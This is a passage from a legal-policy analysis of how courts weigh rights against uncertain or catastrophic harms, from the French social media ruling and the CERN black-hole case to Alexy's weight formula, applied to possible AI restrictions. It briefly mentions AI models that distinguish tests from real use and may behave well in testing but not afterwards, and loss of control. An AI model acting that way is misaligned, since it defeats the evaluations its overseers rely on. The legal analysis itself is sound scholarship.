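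France's Constitutional Council applied similar reasoning in August 2026 to a law that would have barred children under 15 from social media. The ban was due to start on 1 September 2026 for new accounts and 1 January 2027 for existing ones, according to the French government's (2026) defence of the law. Two groups of deputies referred the law to the council before it took effect.

In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the Conseil constitutionnel accepted that parliament could limit children's access to online platforms to protect them from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud. It objected to the breadth of the ban, which covered any platform where users connect, communicate, share content and discover other users. The law exempted online encyclopedias, educational or scientific directories and some open-source software platforms, but not hobby and mutual-aid sites, online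 games with strong social features, or networks that people set up in connection with school activities. The ban could therefore apply to services whose risks to children were not established.

The law also applied to every child under 15, without requiring anyone to consider the child's age, maturity or family situation. Parents could not lift the ban, even if they knew the risks and thought a particular service was appropriate. The council concluded that the ban did not meet the combined requirements of suitability, necessity and proportionality, but did not say which of the three the ban had failed.

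The council also held that the law lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. To keep children out, platforms would have to make everyone prove their age, including adults, and parliament had set no conditions or limits for these checks.

The decision did not find that social media is harmless, or that France may not restrict it. Parliament had reasons to worry about some features of some services, but its law covered nearly all services. Annabelle Richard, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *French child social media ban ruling unlikely to stop EU action*, does not expect the decision to deter EU policymakers from proposing their own measures.

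A broad AI restriction could fail in the same way. Suppose a government has evidence that models trained on virus data could help people make weapons, and responds by restricting every large model, including those that only translate text or write software. It would have evidence of danger for only some of the models it restricted. If it also required every user to prove their identity, it would need rules on what companies could do with the identity documents.

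### Severity and probability

Under German police law, the graver the threatened harm, the less probable it has to be before the police may act. They may clear a railway station over a bomb threat that is probably a hoax, but not over an equally doubtful report of a pickpocket. According to Friedman and Sangiuliano, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy adds that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain the government has to be of the facts behind it.

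The Federal Constitutional Court set a lower limit on the sliding scale in 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia collected about five million records from universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners. The police searched these records by computer for young men who fitted a profile of hidden terrorists, using criteria such as religion and country of birth. A Moroccan student challenged the search.

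The court agreed that the police could act on a lower probability when many lives were threatened, but the probability could not fall to almost nothing, however terrible the threat. The police needed a "concrete danger", meaning facts that made an attack sufficiently probable in the case at hand. The general threat of terrorism since September 2001 was too vague, though signs that particular people were preparing attacks in Germany might have been enough. It mattered to the judges that the search exposed a vast number of people who had done nothing to attract suspicion.

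This floor does not apply to every law. The same court upheld the 2021 curfew on the basis of general infection figures, without asking whether each person confined was likely to infect anybody. The floor concerned police searches of personal data, so it would be most relevant if the authorities wanted to search every cloud customer's records for possible terrorists. A rule requiring a few large companies to report their biggest computations would intrude much less on personal privacy, and a German court would probably accept weaker evidence for it.

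Friedman and Sangiuliano want Canadian courts to defer to the government most when the feared harm is both grave and likely, least when it is neither, and moderately when it is only one of the two. The government would have to produce some evidence of both gravity and likelihood. Friedman and Sangiuliano reject the simpler method of assuming the worst case, because a court that assumes a terrible harm is certain to happen has practically decided the case already.

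The proposal would make judges explain why they were deferring, which judges in the Canadian election cases often fail to do. It is harder to apply if experts cannot agree even roughly on a probability, as with claims that AI could cause human extinction. A judge could still choose the degree of deference in such a case by choosing which expert to believe.

### A ladder of evidence standards

The rulings form a rough ladder, with the least demanding standard at the top of the table:

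| Standard | What the government has to show | Where courts have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | A fear with no evidence behind it | Not enough in *Pfizer* |
| Reasoned apprehension | A logical inference with some support, when the harm is hard to measure | *Harper*; *Taylor* is close |
| Possible risk | A scientific assessment that identifies a serious possible harm, even if the science is incomplete | *Pfizer* |
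| Risk across the rule's scope | Established risks for the services covered, or some way of exempting harmless cases | The French social media decision |
| Evident serious risk | New and reliable data showing a significant danger | *Fidenato* |
| Concrete danger | Facts that make harm sufficiently probable in the case at hand | The German data-screening ruling |

The order is approximate, since the French decision was about breadth and the others were mainly about the strength of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's standard in *TikTok*, a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, belongs near reasoned apprehension.

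Three feared harms fall on different rungs of this ladder, judging by the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The evidence is strongest for cyber misuse, which is already happening. The experts found that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. A government would still have to show how much a particular model adds to what attackers can do without it. The experts were also unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. The evidence of misuse is easily enough to show a possible risk, and for a model that performed very well in hacking tests, it might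 also show an evident serious risk. To show a concrete danger, the authorities would need facts about a particular attacker or target.

Biological misuse fits the *Pfizer* standard. The experts reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The EU judge left the antibiotics ban in force in 1999 on a very similar finding. It remains uncertain how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still stop an attacker. The evidence would probably support a provisional restriction, but not one that is lawful only when a serious risk is evident. A trial in which novices did much better at relevant laboratory work with a model than without it could change that.

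Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect. The experts judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Models have advanced considerably since then, so they may no longer lack those abilities. Given the test results, the fear is more than conjecture and is roughly a reasoned apprehension. A court might well accept that as grounds for making developers report dangerous behaviour, but it would probably want more evidence before letting a government ban the publication of a model's weights for this reason alone.

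## What have courts done when the feared harm was a catastrophe?

Tobacco, farm antibiotics and social media can do great harm, but some experts fear that an AI system that escapes human control could end civilisation. Judges have little experience of harm on this scale, but in four well-known cases one side argued that mass death or the end of the world was at stake.

In three of these cases, citizens asked a court to protect them from a danger their government was tolerating. In the fourth, a government asked a court to stop a magazine from publishing. A dispute over AI could take either form, with a citizen suing to make a government halt the training of a model or a developer suing to lift a restriction.

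### Cruise missiles in Canada

In July 1983 the Canadian government decided to let the United States test cruise missiles in Canada. Operation Dismantle, a group opposed to the nuclear arms race, sued on 20 July together with 26 other peace organisations (Pendergrast, 1983, *Canada tests the Charter*). The group argued that the tests would make nuclear war, and an attack on Canada, more likely, and so would violate the right to life, liberty and security of the person in section 7 of the Canadian Charter (Young, 2010, *Operation Dismantle v. The Queen*). It asked for an injunction to stop the tests.

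The government called the suit "frivolous and vexatious" and asked the courts to dismiss it before hearing any evidence. The judges therefore had to decide whether the group could ever prove its claim, and did not decide whether it was true. The trial judge thought proof might be possible, but the appeal court disagreed. The group's president, James Stark, conceded to The Peace Calendar that proving the case would not be easy.

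In 1985 all six Supreme Court judges who decided the case rejected the claim. Five of them found the link between the government's decision and the feared war "too uncertain, speculative and hypothetical". No one could show that the tests were more likely to cause a war than to deter one.

Justice Bertha Wilson thought that a court should not decide in advance what a party could prove, but that the group would have lost even with perfect evidence. She reasoned that governments constantly make choices that raise or lower the risk to their citizens, and that a higher risk does not automatically violate a right. For example, a government that declares war to preserve the nation's liberty puts its citizens in danger but does not breach section 7. The other judges agreed with her that the Charter applies to cabinet decisions about defence, so the government did not win merely because the case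 concerned nuclear strategy.

### The reactor at Kalkar

A fast-breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, much of it plutonium. In December 1972 the German authorities issued the first construction permit for one at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected the claim. The higher administrative court took it more seriously because large-scale use of plutonium could affect public safety and civil liberties. It thought parliament should have written more specific rules for breeder reactors, and referred the question to the constitutional court.

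In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges thought this open wording safer than a fixed list of requirements, since it obliged operators to keep up with new discoveries. They also read into the Act a sliding scale like the one in German police law, under which the more severe the possible harm, the less probable it must be to require precautions.

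Even so, no one could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The judges held that a licence could be lawful despite this residual risk, which is the possibility of an accident that remains after the authorities have taken every precaution that science calls for. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) later explained that nobody in a society built on science and technology can escape such uncertainties, so all citizens have to bear them.

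The judges admitted that only the future would show whether breeder technology was useful or harmful. They left the decision to parliament and the government because the law contained no criteria for a court to apply. But parliament had to watch for new dangers and act if they became probable.

Politicians eventually stopped the reactor. According to a history of the project, *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished the reactor in 1985 but could not get an operating permit because the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia had decided to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

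### Black holes at CERN

The parties in the CERN case disagreed about whether there was any danger at all, whereas nobody at Kalkar disputed that plutonium was deadly. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, had built the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. Some theories of gravity suggested that the collisions might produce microscopic black holes. A German woman living in Zurich feared that one of them would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps in less than five years. She wanted the courts to make Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, press for limiting the collider to energies that older accelerators had already used.

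Most physicists thought the collider was safe. They expected any microscopic black hole to evaporate at once, and they had evidence that one would be harmless even if it didn't. Cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere since long before accelerators existed, without doing any damage. And if such black holes could destroy planets or stars, certain very dense stars that astronomers observe could not exist. The woman relied on a few scientists who disagreed, and added ideas of her own that nobody had published or worked out even in outline.

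The German Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint, but its principles were more favourable to people in her position than the result suggests. The sliding scale determines when the state must act to protect life, as well as when it may. If a scientific project might cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, current science must practically exclude that outcome. Where experts are discussing an intelligible route to catastrophe, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions. If the state is taking part in the project, it must stop participating.

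The judges ruled against the woman because she had not given a "coherent account" of how the collider would cause the disaster (translation quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). She had to answer the counter-arguments at a reasonable technical level without contradicting the established knowledge of the field, and she could not simply challenge the government to prove her wrong. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could halt any research project by predicting a disaster to fit it.

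The judges held her to this minimum despite the size of the disaster she feared. They ruled that the state is obliged to act against a threat to the whole Earth only if someone has first substantiated the warning. Another German court later also rejected the black hole claim, relying on CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

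### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the U.S. Department of Energy to check the technical details of an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, and the magazine's editor wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile and prevented public debate. The department replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

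American courts are extremely reluctant to forbid a publication in advance. In 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts of a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design. He believed it was the first such injunction in American history.

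The evidence consisted of sworn statements. The Secretaries of State and Defense said the article would help more countries get the bomb. The eminent physicist Hans Bethe said the public literature did not contain the design it described. The magazine's experts answered that any diligent reader could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. Warren considered appointing experts of his own, but decided this would only add more conflicting opinions.

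The judge found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by avoiding dead ends. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which suggested to him that the secret still had value.

He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be corrected later. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk". He considered how bad each mistake would be but not how likely the annihilation was. The judges in *Dennis*, the 1951 case about Communist Party leaders, had at least included probability in their formula.

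The magazine soon returned to court with evidence that the information was already public. For several years, the government had mistakenly kept reports containing the same concepts on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, its weapons laboratory. In a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) ruling that June, Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports, but he kept the injunction in force.

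Then another newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed a computer programmer's letter about the bomb. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Justice Department dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The injunction had bound one magazine and could do little about others who could work out the same things. The proportionality test would treat that weakness as a problem of suitability.

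### Are courts harder on citizens than on governments?

The citizens lost all three of their cases, and the government won its injunction. These outcomes may suggest, but do not establish, that judges demand more from citizens who warn of a catastrophe than from governments that do.

| Case | Who warned of catastrophe | What the parties disputed | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Dismantle | Peace groups | Whether missile tests would make war more likely | The government |
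| Kalkar | A neighbour of the reactor | Whether the law controlled a known danger well enough | The government |
| CERN | A citizen | Whether there was any danger | The government |
| *The Progressive* | The government | Whether an article would help other countries build a known weapon | The government, until others published |

But the government won every time, whether it was minimizing the danger or emphasizing it. The judges may have trusted officials' assessment of the danger, or they may have been biased against citizens, and four cases are too few to tell which. The cases also came from three countries and raised different legal questions. The Canadian judges ruled before anyone had presented evidence, while Warren issued a temporary order that no higher court reviewed. Only one case involved a government defending a restriction.

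Less apocalyptic cases only partly fit the pattern. In 2012, London residents lost a challenge to the defence ministry's decision to put a missile system on their roof for the Olympics. Double Aspect's *Operation Dismantle at the Olympics* (2012) compares their case with the Canadian one. But people living among toxic waste in Campania won against Italy. Governments also lost the cases over the Pentagon Papers and Germany's computer search for hidden terrorists, although each had invoked national security. Judges seem to care a good deal about whether the hazard is real and whether the government can connect it to the case.

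The legal standards are better evidence than the score. In the CERN order, the German judges explained that the state violates its duty to protect life only if it has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. When the state restricts a right, however, it has to justify the restriction at all four stages of the proportionality test. German law therefore openly makes it harder for citizens to win a claim for protection than to challenge a restriction. This is defensible because there are usually many ways to protect people from a danger and choosing among them is a political task, whereas a restriction is a single measure that a court can examine.

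A danger can therefore be too speculative to force a government to act and still be serious enough to permit it to act. A developer who cited the CERN order against an AI restriction would overstate what it decided, because the judges left the assessment of the collider to the government. If the government had been more cautious than most physicists and had persuaded CERN to limit the collider's energy, the same judges might well have deferred to that too, although the physicists could then have invoked their freedom of research.

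### Experts with a stake in the answer

The German judges relied on the government, which relied on the physicists. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because judges cannot check the physics without experts, and the collider was the most important project in the experts' own field. Johnson says the experts in such a case fear either for their livelihoods or for their lives. American courts often ask whether specialists generally accept a theory, but that test is of little use when the complaint is that the specialists have misjudged the danger of their own experiment.

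CERN's safety case came from people close to the laboratory. A panel of five employees relied on a paper by a sixth employee and a physicist who was about to take up a visiting post there. The argument also changed. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but by 2001 new theories implied that CERN's could. In 2003 the safety argument was that any black holes would evaporate. A respected theorist questioned this the following year, and CERN eventually relied on other arguments, including the one about dense stars.

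Johnson also borrows a point from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When experts calculate a risk, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose experts calculate that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 10,000 that their argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the experts' figure. These numbers are invented, but when a calculated risk is very small, most of the danger may come from the possibility that the experts are mistaken.

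Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and the process, which they can understand, without trying to evaluate the equations. They could ask how new the underlying theory is, how many untested assumptions the analysis depends on, whether doubters can speak freely and who pays the authors. Investigators of the *Columbia* space shuttle disaster did something similar when they blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that hit the wing. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider, but thinks the question deserved a proper hearing.

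Johnson lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that could produce the next such case, and they raise much of the same problem. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies hold much of the evidence. But particle physicists were almost unanimous that the collider was safe, whereas AI experts disagree in public and many warn about their own field. Witnesses who speak against their own interest are usually more credible, but that rule is harder to apply here because a company that warns about AI may gain from a reputation for building powerful systems, or from regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. Researchers who study AI risk also have an interest, since their funding depends on people taking the risk seriously.

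Some AI risks are also easier to test than the theory that the collider would create a dangerous black hole, which nobody could have confirmed without destroying the Earth. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps novices with steps towards a weapon before anyone builds one. Loss of control is harder to test, and so closer to the collider case, because a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well afterwards.

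Johnson wrote about citizens challenging scientists, but the same questions apply to the witnesses a government calls to defend a restriction. In the *Progressive* case, some of the officials who called the article dangerous ran the secrecy system it attacked. A judge reviewing an AI restriction would want to know whether the agency's experts had a similar reason to find danger.

### Is there a duty to prevent extinction?

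Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability, but consider it generally accepted that the risk is not zero, and the harm would be enormous and irreversible. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the right to life in human rights law, it requires states to act now rather than merely allowing them to. They believe existing AI rules do not satisfy this duty because those rules cover narrower matters such as consumer safety and privacy.

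The argument is weak because it relies on the risk being "not zero". On Johnson's reasoning, the risk from the collider was not zero either, since the physicists could have been wrong, and the same is true of many other experiments. If any non-zero risk of extinction created a duty, the severity of the imagined harm would be enough to create one, however unlikely the harm. The German judges rejected that reasoning in the CERN case. The legal premise is also disputable, since international lawyers do not agree that the precautionary principle binds every state.

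A more modest version of the argument survives this objection. AI researchers have published detailed accounts of how a system might escape control, critics have answered them, and experiments provide evidence about some of the steps. This work is much closer to the coherent account the German judges wanted than anything the woman in Zurich offered. It would also be hard to argue that science has practically excluded the danger when many experts in the field are warning of it. A German court could therefore find that the state has to do something about extinction risk from AI.

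The duty to do something might not require much, however. A state that tests advanced models and makes developers report dangerous behaviour would probably meet the German standard, because its measures are neither absent nor obviously useless. The duty would be most useful against a government that ignored the risk entirely, and would give a court little help in choosing between compute monitoring and a ban on publishing model weights.

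## Can rights be weighed against a harm of unknown probability?

The German judges in the Kalkar and CERN cases used a sliding scale of gravity and probability, but they did not say how much graver a harm must be to make up for a lower probability. The legal theorist Robert Alexy has expressed this kind of weighing as an arithmetic formula. Judges don't normally calculate with it, but it shows what they have to assume to reach a given result.

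### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, begins with the rule that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. The formula combines this with Alexy's other rule, that heavier interferences require more certain facts:

W = (I1 × A1 × R1) / (I2 × A2 × R2)

Everything marked 1 concerns the right that the government restricts, and everything marked 2 concerns the interest it wants to protect.

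| Symbol | Meaning | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | How seriously the measure interferes with the right | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| I2 | How seriously the protected interest would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| A1, A2 | Abstract weight: how important the right and the interest are in general, whatever the facts of the case | 1, 2 or 4 |
| R1, R2 | How reliable the evidence is on each side | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |
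| W | The weight of the right in this particular case | The result |

If W is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is below 1, the protected interest prevails. If W is exactly 1, there is a tie, and the legislature is free to adopt the measure or not, as Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. Life has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes, but many constitutional rights have the same abstract weight, in which case A1 and A2 cancel out.

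One of Alexy's examples is about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later used a slur about his disability. A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered this a serious interference with free expression (4). It thought the first insult did at most moderate harm (2), because it belonged to a running joke about people's surnames. The ratio is 4/2 = 2, and the court held that the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. The slur did serious harm (4), which gives 4/4 = 1, and the court let the award for it stand.

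Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* uses a data-screening case to examine whether the formula can make balancing more rational. The formula also easily fits Germany's 2006 ruling on the computer search for hidden terrorists. If the search was a serious interference and the general threat of terrorism was only plausible evidence of an attack, W is 4 / (4 × 1/2) = 2, and the search is unlawful. With reliable evidence of a planned attack, the two sides would tie and the police could go ahead. This fit proves little, because anyone who has read the judgment can choose scores that lead to it.

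Alexy also works backwards with a German ruling on cannabis. The court upheld the criminal ban although it found the case for its necessity merely "maintainable", the middle grade of reliability. The harm to public health could therefore score no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2. Since the court upheld the ban, Alexy infers that it must have been at most a moderate interference with liberty. It is odd to judge the seriousness of a criminal prohibition by whether a court upheld it. A judge who wanted to uphold a law could choose scores that produce that result without making any error in the arithmetic.

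### Two AI restrictions in numbers

Suppose a government bans developers from publishing the weights of any highly capable model because somebody might use them to kill a great many people. Assume that the ban is certain (1) to interfere seriously (4) with developers' expression and research, and that the feared harm is also serious (4) but the evidence for it is only plausible (1/2). With equal abstract weights, W = (4 × 1) / (4 × 1/2) = 2, so the ban fails.

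Now suppose the government only requires a few large companies to report when they start a very large training run. Assume this burden is light (1) and certain (1). The government fears that a model will escape human control, which would be serious (4), but assume its evidence only reaches the lowest grade, "not evidently false" (1/4). Then W = (1 × 1) / (4 × 1/4) = 1. This is a tie, so the legislature may choose whether to impose the duty.

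These inputs are assumptions, and a change of one grade in any of several places would alter the result:

| Changed assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: the evidence of harm becomes reliable | 4 / (4 × 1) = 1 | Tie, so the ban is allowed |
| Ban: exceptions for vetted researchers make it a moderate interference | 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Tie, so the ban is allowed |
| Ban: life has twice the abstract weight of expression | 4 / (4 × 2 × 1/2) = 1 | Tie, so the ban is allowed |
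| Duty: companies must also hand over customers' records, a moderate interference | 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2 | The duty fails |
| Duty: the feared harm is only moderate | 1 / (2 × 1/4) = 2 | The duty fails |
| Duty: the evidence becomes plausible | 1 / (4 × 1/2) = 1/2 | The duty clearly passes |

If the abstract weights are equal, merely plausible evidence cannot justify a serious and certain interference, because the government's side of the formula cannot exceed 4 × 1/2 = 2. A government defending the ban would have to show that its evidence was better than plausible, that the interference was less serious than it appeared, or that the right to life should have a greater abstract weight.

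The reliability score also covers two separate questions, whether the danger is real and whether the measure would reduce it. In the cannabis case, the score concerned whether the ban was necessary to avert the danger. A government might therefore prove beyond doubt that a model could help poisoners and still receive a low R2 score, if poisoners could download a similar model from abroad.

The numbers are partly a convention. If "serious" counted as 3 instead of 4, the reporting duty would score 1 / (3 × 1/4) = 4/3 and fail. Alexy prefers numbers that double because rights should become disproportionately harder to override as the interference grows. That is a good reason for the scale to get steeper, but it doesn't determine how steep it should be.

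If judges only compared the seriousness of two harms, the numbers given to the grades wouldn't matter, since "serious" outranks "light" whatever numbers stand for them. Once judges multiply by reliability, the size of the gaps between the grades can decide the case. Weighing the reporting duty therefore requires a cardinal scale, which measures the distances between grades, rather than an ordinal one, which only ranks them. *On Apples and Oranges*, in which Martin Borowski defends balancing, discusses which of the two Alexy's scale is closer to.

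### Expected value and the ceiling

A chemical accident that kills several hundred people in one town would score 4 for seriousness, and so would human extinction, because 4 is the highest score. If the evidence for each were equally reliable, the formula would give the same result for both.

Expected value sets no upper limit on the weight a possible harm can have. The calculation multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds the results. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths counts as 10,000 deaths, and the same chance of killing all eight billion people counts as eight million. A restriction gets credit only for the risk it removes, so halving the 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths would save 5,000 lives in expectation.

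The probability of a harm is different from the reliability of the evidence for it. An engineer may have reliable evidence that a valve fails only once in 1,000 years. Alexy's formula has no separate symbol for probability, so a judge has to include it in either the seriousness of the harm or the reliability of the evidence. With the worst AI risks, the evidence is incomplete and the probability is disputed, so a judge can easily count the same doubt twice.

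The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but doesn't explain how to combine them. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) consider expected value the most straightforward reading but think it is insufficient, partly because an extremely severe harm could count as a minimal risk if it were improbable enough. They argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which officials assess how bad a harm would be before they consider its probability. For example, they point out that the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, based on how severely it affects people's rights and without calculating probability.

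Many critics of expected value have the opposite worry, that remote catastrophes will count for too much. Which worry is justified depends on how one measures severity. On a scale from 1 to 10, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds a negligible 0.00001 to the total. If one counts deaths, the same chance equals 8,000 expected deaths and outweighs many ordinary dangers. If one also counts everybody who would otherwise have been born, it outweighs nearly everything.

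Weighing rights against a possible harm requires someone to estimate the harm's probability. Gasiola and colleagues list the use of AI to create a bioweapon among the events whose probability is especially hard to measure because they are so rare or have never happened. An estimate based only on past frequencies may be zero, while one that starts from a prior estimate will be higher. A cautious regulator could use the top of the plausible range. For example, after 1,000 independent tests without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 3 in 1,000.

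The answer also depends on what counts as one event. If each conversation with a chatbot independently has a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to a disaster, then the chance of at least one disaster in a year with a billion conversations is nearly 10%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever definition of an event gives the lowest probability, or by collecting less data so that they observe fewer harms. They recommend estimating the probability under several definitions. A court could reasonably ask the same of a government, which may be tempted to choose the highest figure.

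### Would a finer scale help?

Alexy also offers a nine-grade scale, which splits each of the three original grades into three, so that a harm can be at the bottom, middle or top of the serious range. The values double at each step, from 1 to 256. Imprisoning someone for life for dropping a cigar stub in the street would score 256/1 = 256 in favour of freedom. Alexy doubts that anyone could use a much finer scale, because nobody understands what "seriously slightly moderate" means, and judges cannot justify a score they don't understand.

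Using nine grades would slightly raise the maximum weight a harm can have. Suppose the ban on publishing weights is at the bottom of the serious range (64), extinction is at the top (256), and the evidence is plausible (1/2). The result is 64 / (256 × 1/2) = 1/2, and the ban stands. If the feared harm is instead a local accident that might kill a few hundred people, also scored at 64, the result is 64 / (64 × 1/2) = 2, and the ban fails. The finer scale therefore distinguishes the two disasters, but extinction counts for only four times as much as the accident.

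But it also makes weak evidence less of an obstacle. The lowest grade of reliability divides a score by four, and two extra grades of severity offset this. An extinction scenario that was merely "not evidently false" would score 256 × 1/4 = 64 and tie with the ban. A government could then impose a serious restriction because of a scenario that nobody had disproved. Judges could avoid this by adding more grades of reliability too, which Alexy allows.

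Nearly everyone thinks the end of humanity is far worse than a factory explosion, so the ceiling looks like a defect. Its defenders can answer that it protects people from extravagant predictions. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an immense reward in return. The victim doubts the promise, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to make up for the doubt. Without a ceiling, a government could similarly justify restricting rights by predicting a disaster large enough to make up for any doubt that it will happen.

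The German judges in the CERN case solved this problem differently. They put no limit on how much weight a catastrophe could be given, but they required a coherent account of how it would happen. That seems better, because a well-supported extinction risk can then justify more restriction than a well-supported local risk, and an invented risk can't justify any.

The ceiling also protects rights only partly. Reliability never falls below 1/4 on Alexy's scale, so on the three-grade version any predicted catastrophe scores at least 4 × 1/4 = 1 unless the prediction is evidently false. That is enough to tie with any light restriction. A legislature could cite the same unlikely disaster to justify one light duty after another, and each would pass if judges considered it alone. They would notice the problem only if they added up the burdens.

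### Dennis and Brandenburg

American judges once used a test much like expected value to decide how far the government could restrict speech. In the late 1940s, the government prosecuted eleven leaders of the U.S. Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise a party for that purpose. Nobody accused them of starting an uprising. Courts had previously asked whether speech created a "clear and present danger", and a revolution did not appear imminent.

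Learned Hand, one of the judges who heard their appeal, reinterpreted the test. A court should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction needed to avoid the danger. Hand had proposed a similar test for accidents in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. The owner was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

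In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion that three other justices joined. He reasoned that the government did not have to wait until a revolt was about to begin.

The formula required discounting the harm by its improbability, but nobody put a number on that improbability. The overthrow of the government is so grave that even a small chance of it can justify substantial restrictions, and in 1951 few officials were inclined to call the chance negligible. Justice William Douglas did so in his dissent, describing American Communists as "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" to whom hardly anyone was listening.

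The Supreme Court replaced this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had said in a filmed speech that there might have to be some revenge against the government, and Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if it is directed at producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The Court did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but the gravity of a harm can no longer make up for its being unlikely or distant, so the Constitution protects a speaker who calls for a revolution someday, however terrible it would be.

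*Brandenburg* would be of limited use to an AI developer, because it deals with advocacy of lawbreaking, and model weights and laboratory instructions aren't advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, although the book had not called for imminent violence. But the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, and most AI developers would not concede that.

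The history suggests that discounting a harm by its improbability protects people poorly when the probability is unknown and people are frightened. *Brandenburg* offers more protection because its judges did most of the weighing in advance and turned it into a rule. Some critics of proportionality want courts to use rules like this for all rights.

### Is there a common measure?

Expected value can be used to compare one risk of death with another, but a court reviewing an AI restriction has to weigh a risk of death against a loss of freedom. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1988 that weighing such different interests is like judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for this weighing, so judges do it either arbitrarily or out of habit.

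The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009) that the language of weights makes moral choices look like neutral measurements. Webber (2010) agrees in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship* that proportionality "conceals more than it reveals", and complains elsewhere that judges rarely name the property they are supposed to measure. A judge who says that security outweighs privacy has stated a conclusion, perhaps without explaining the reasons for it.

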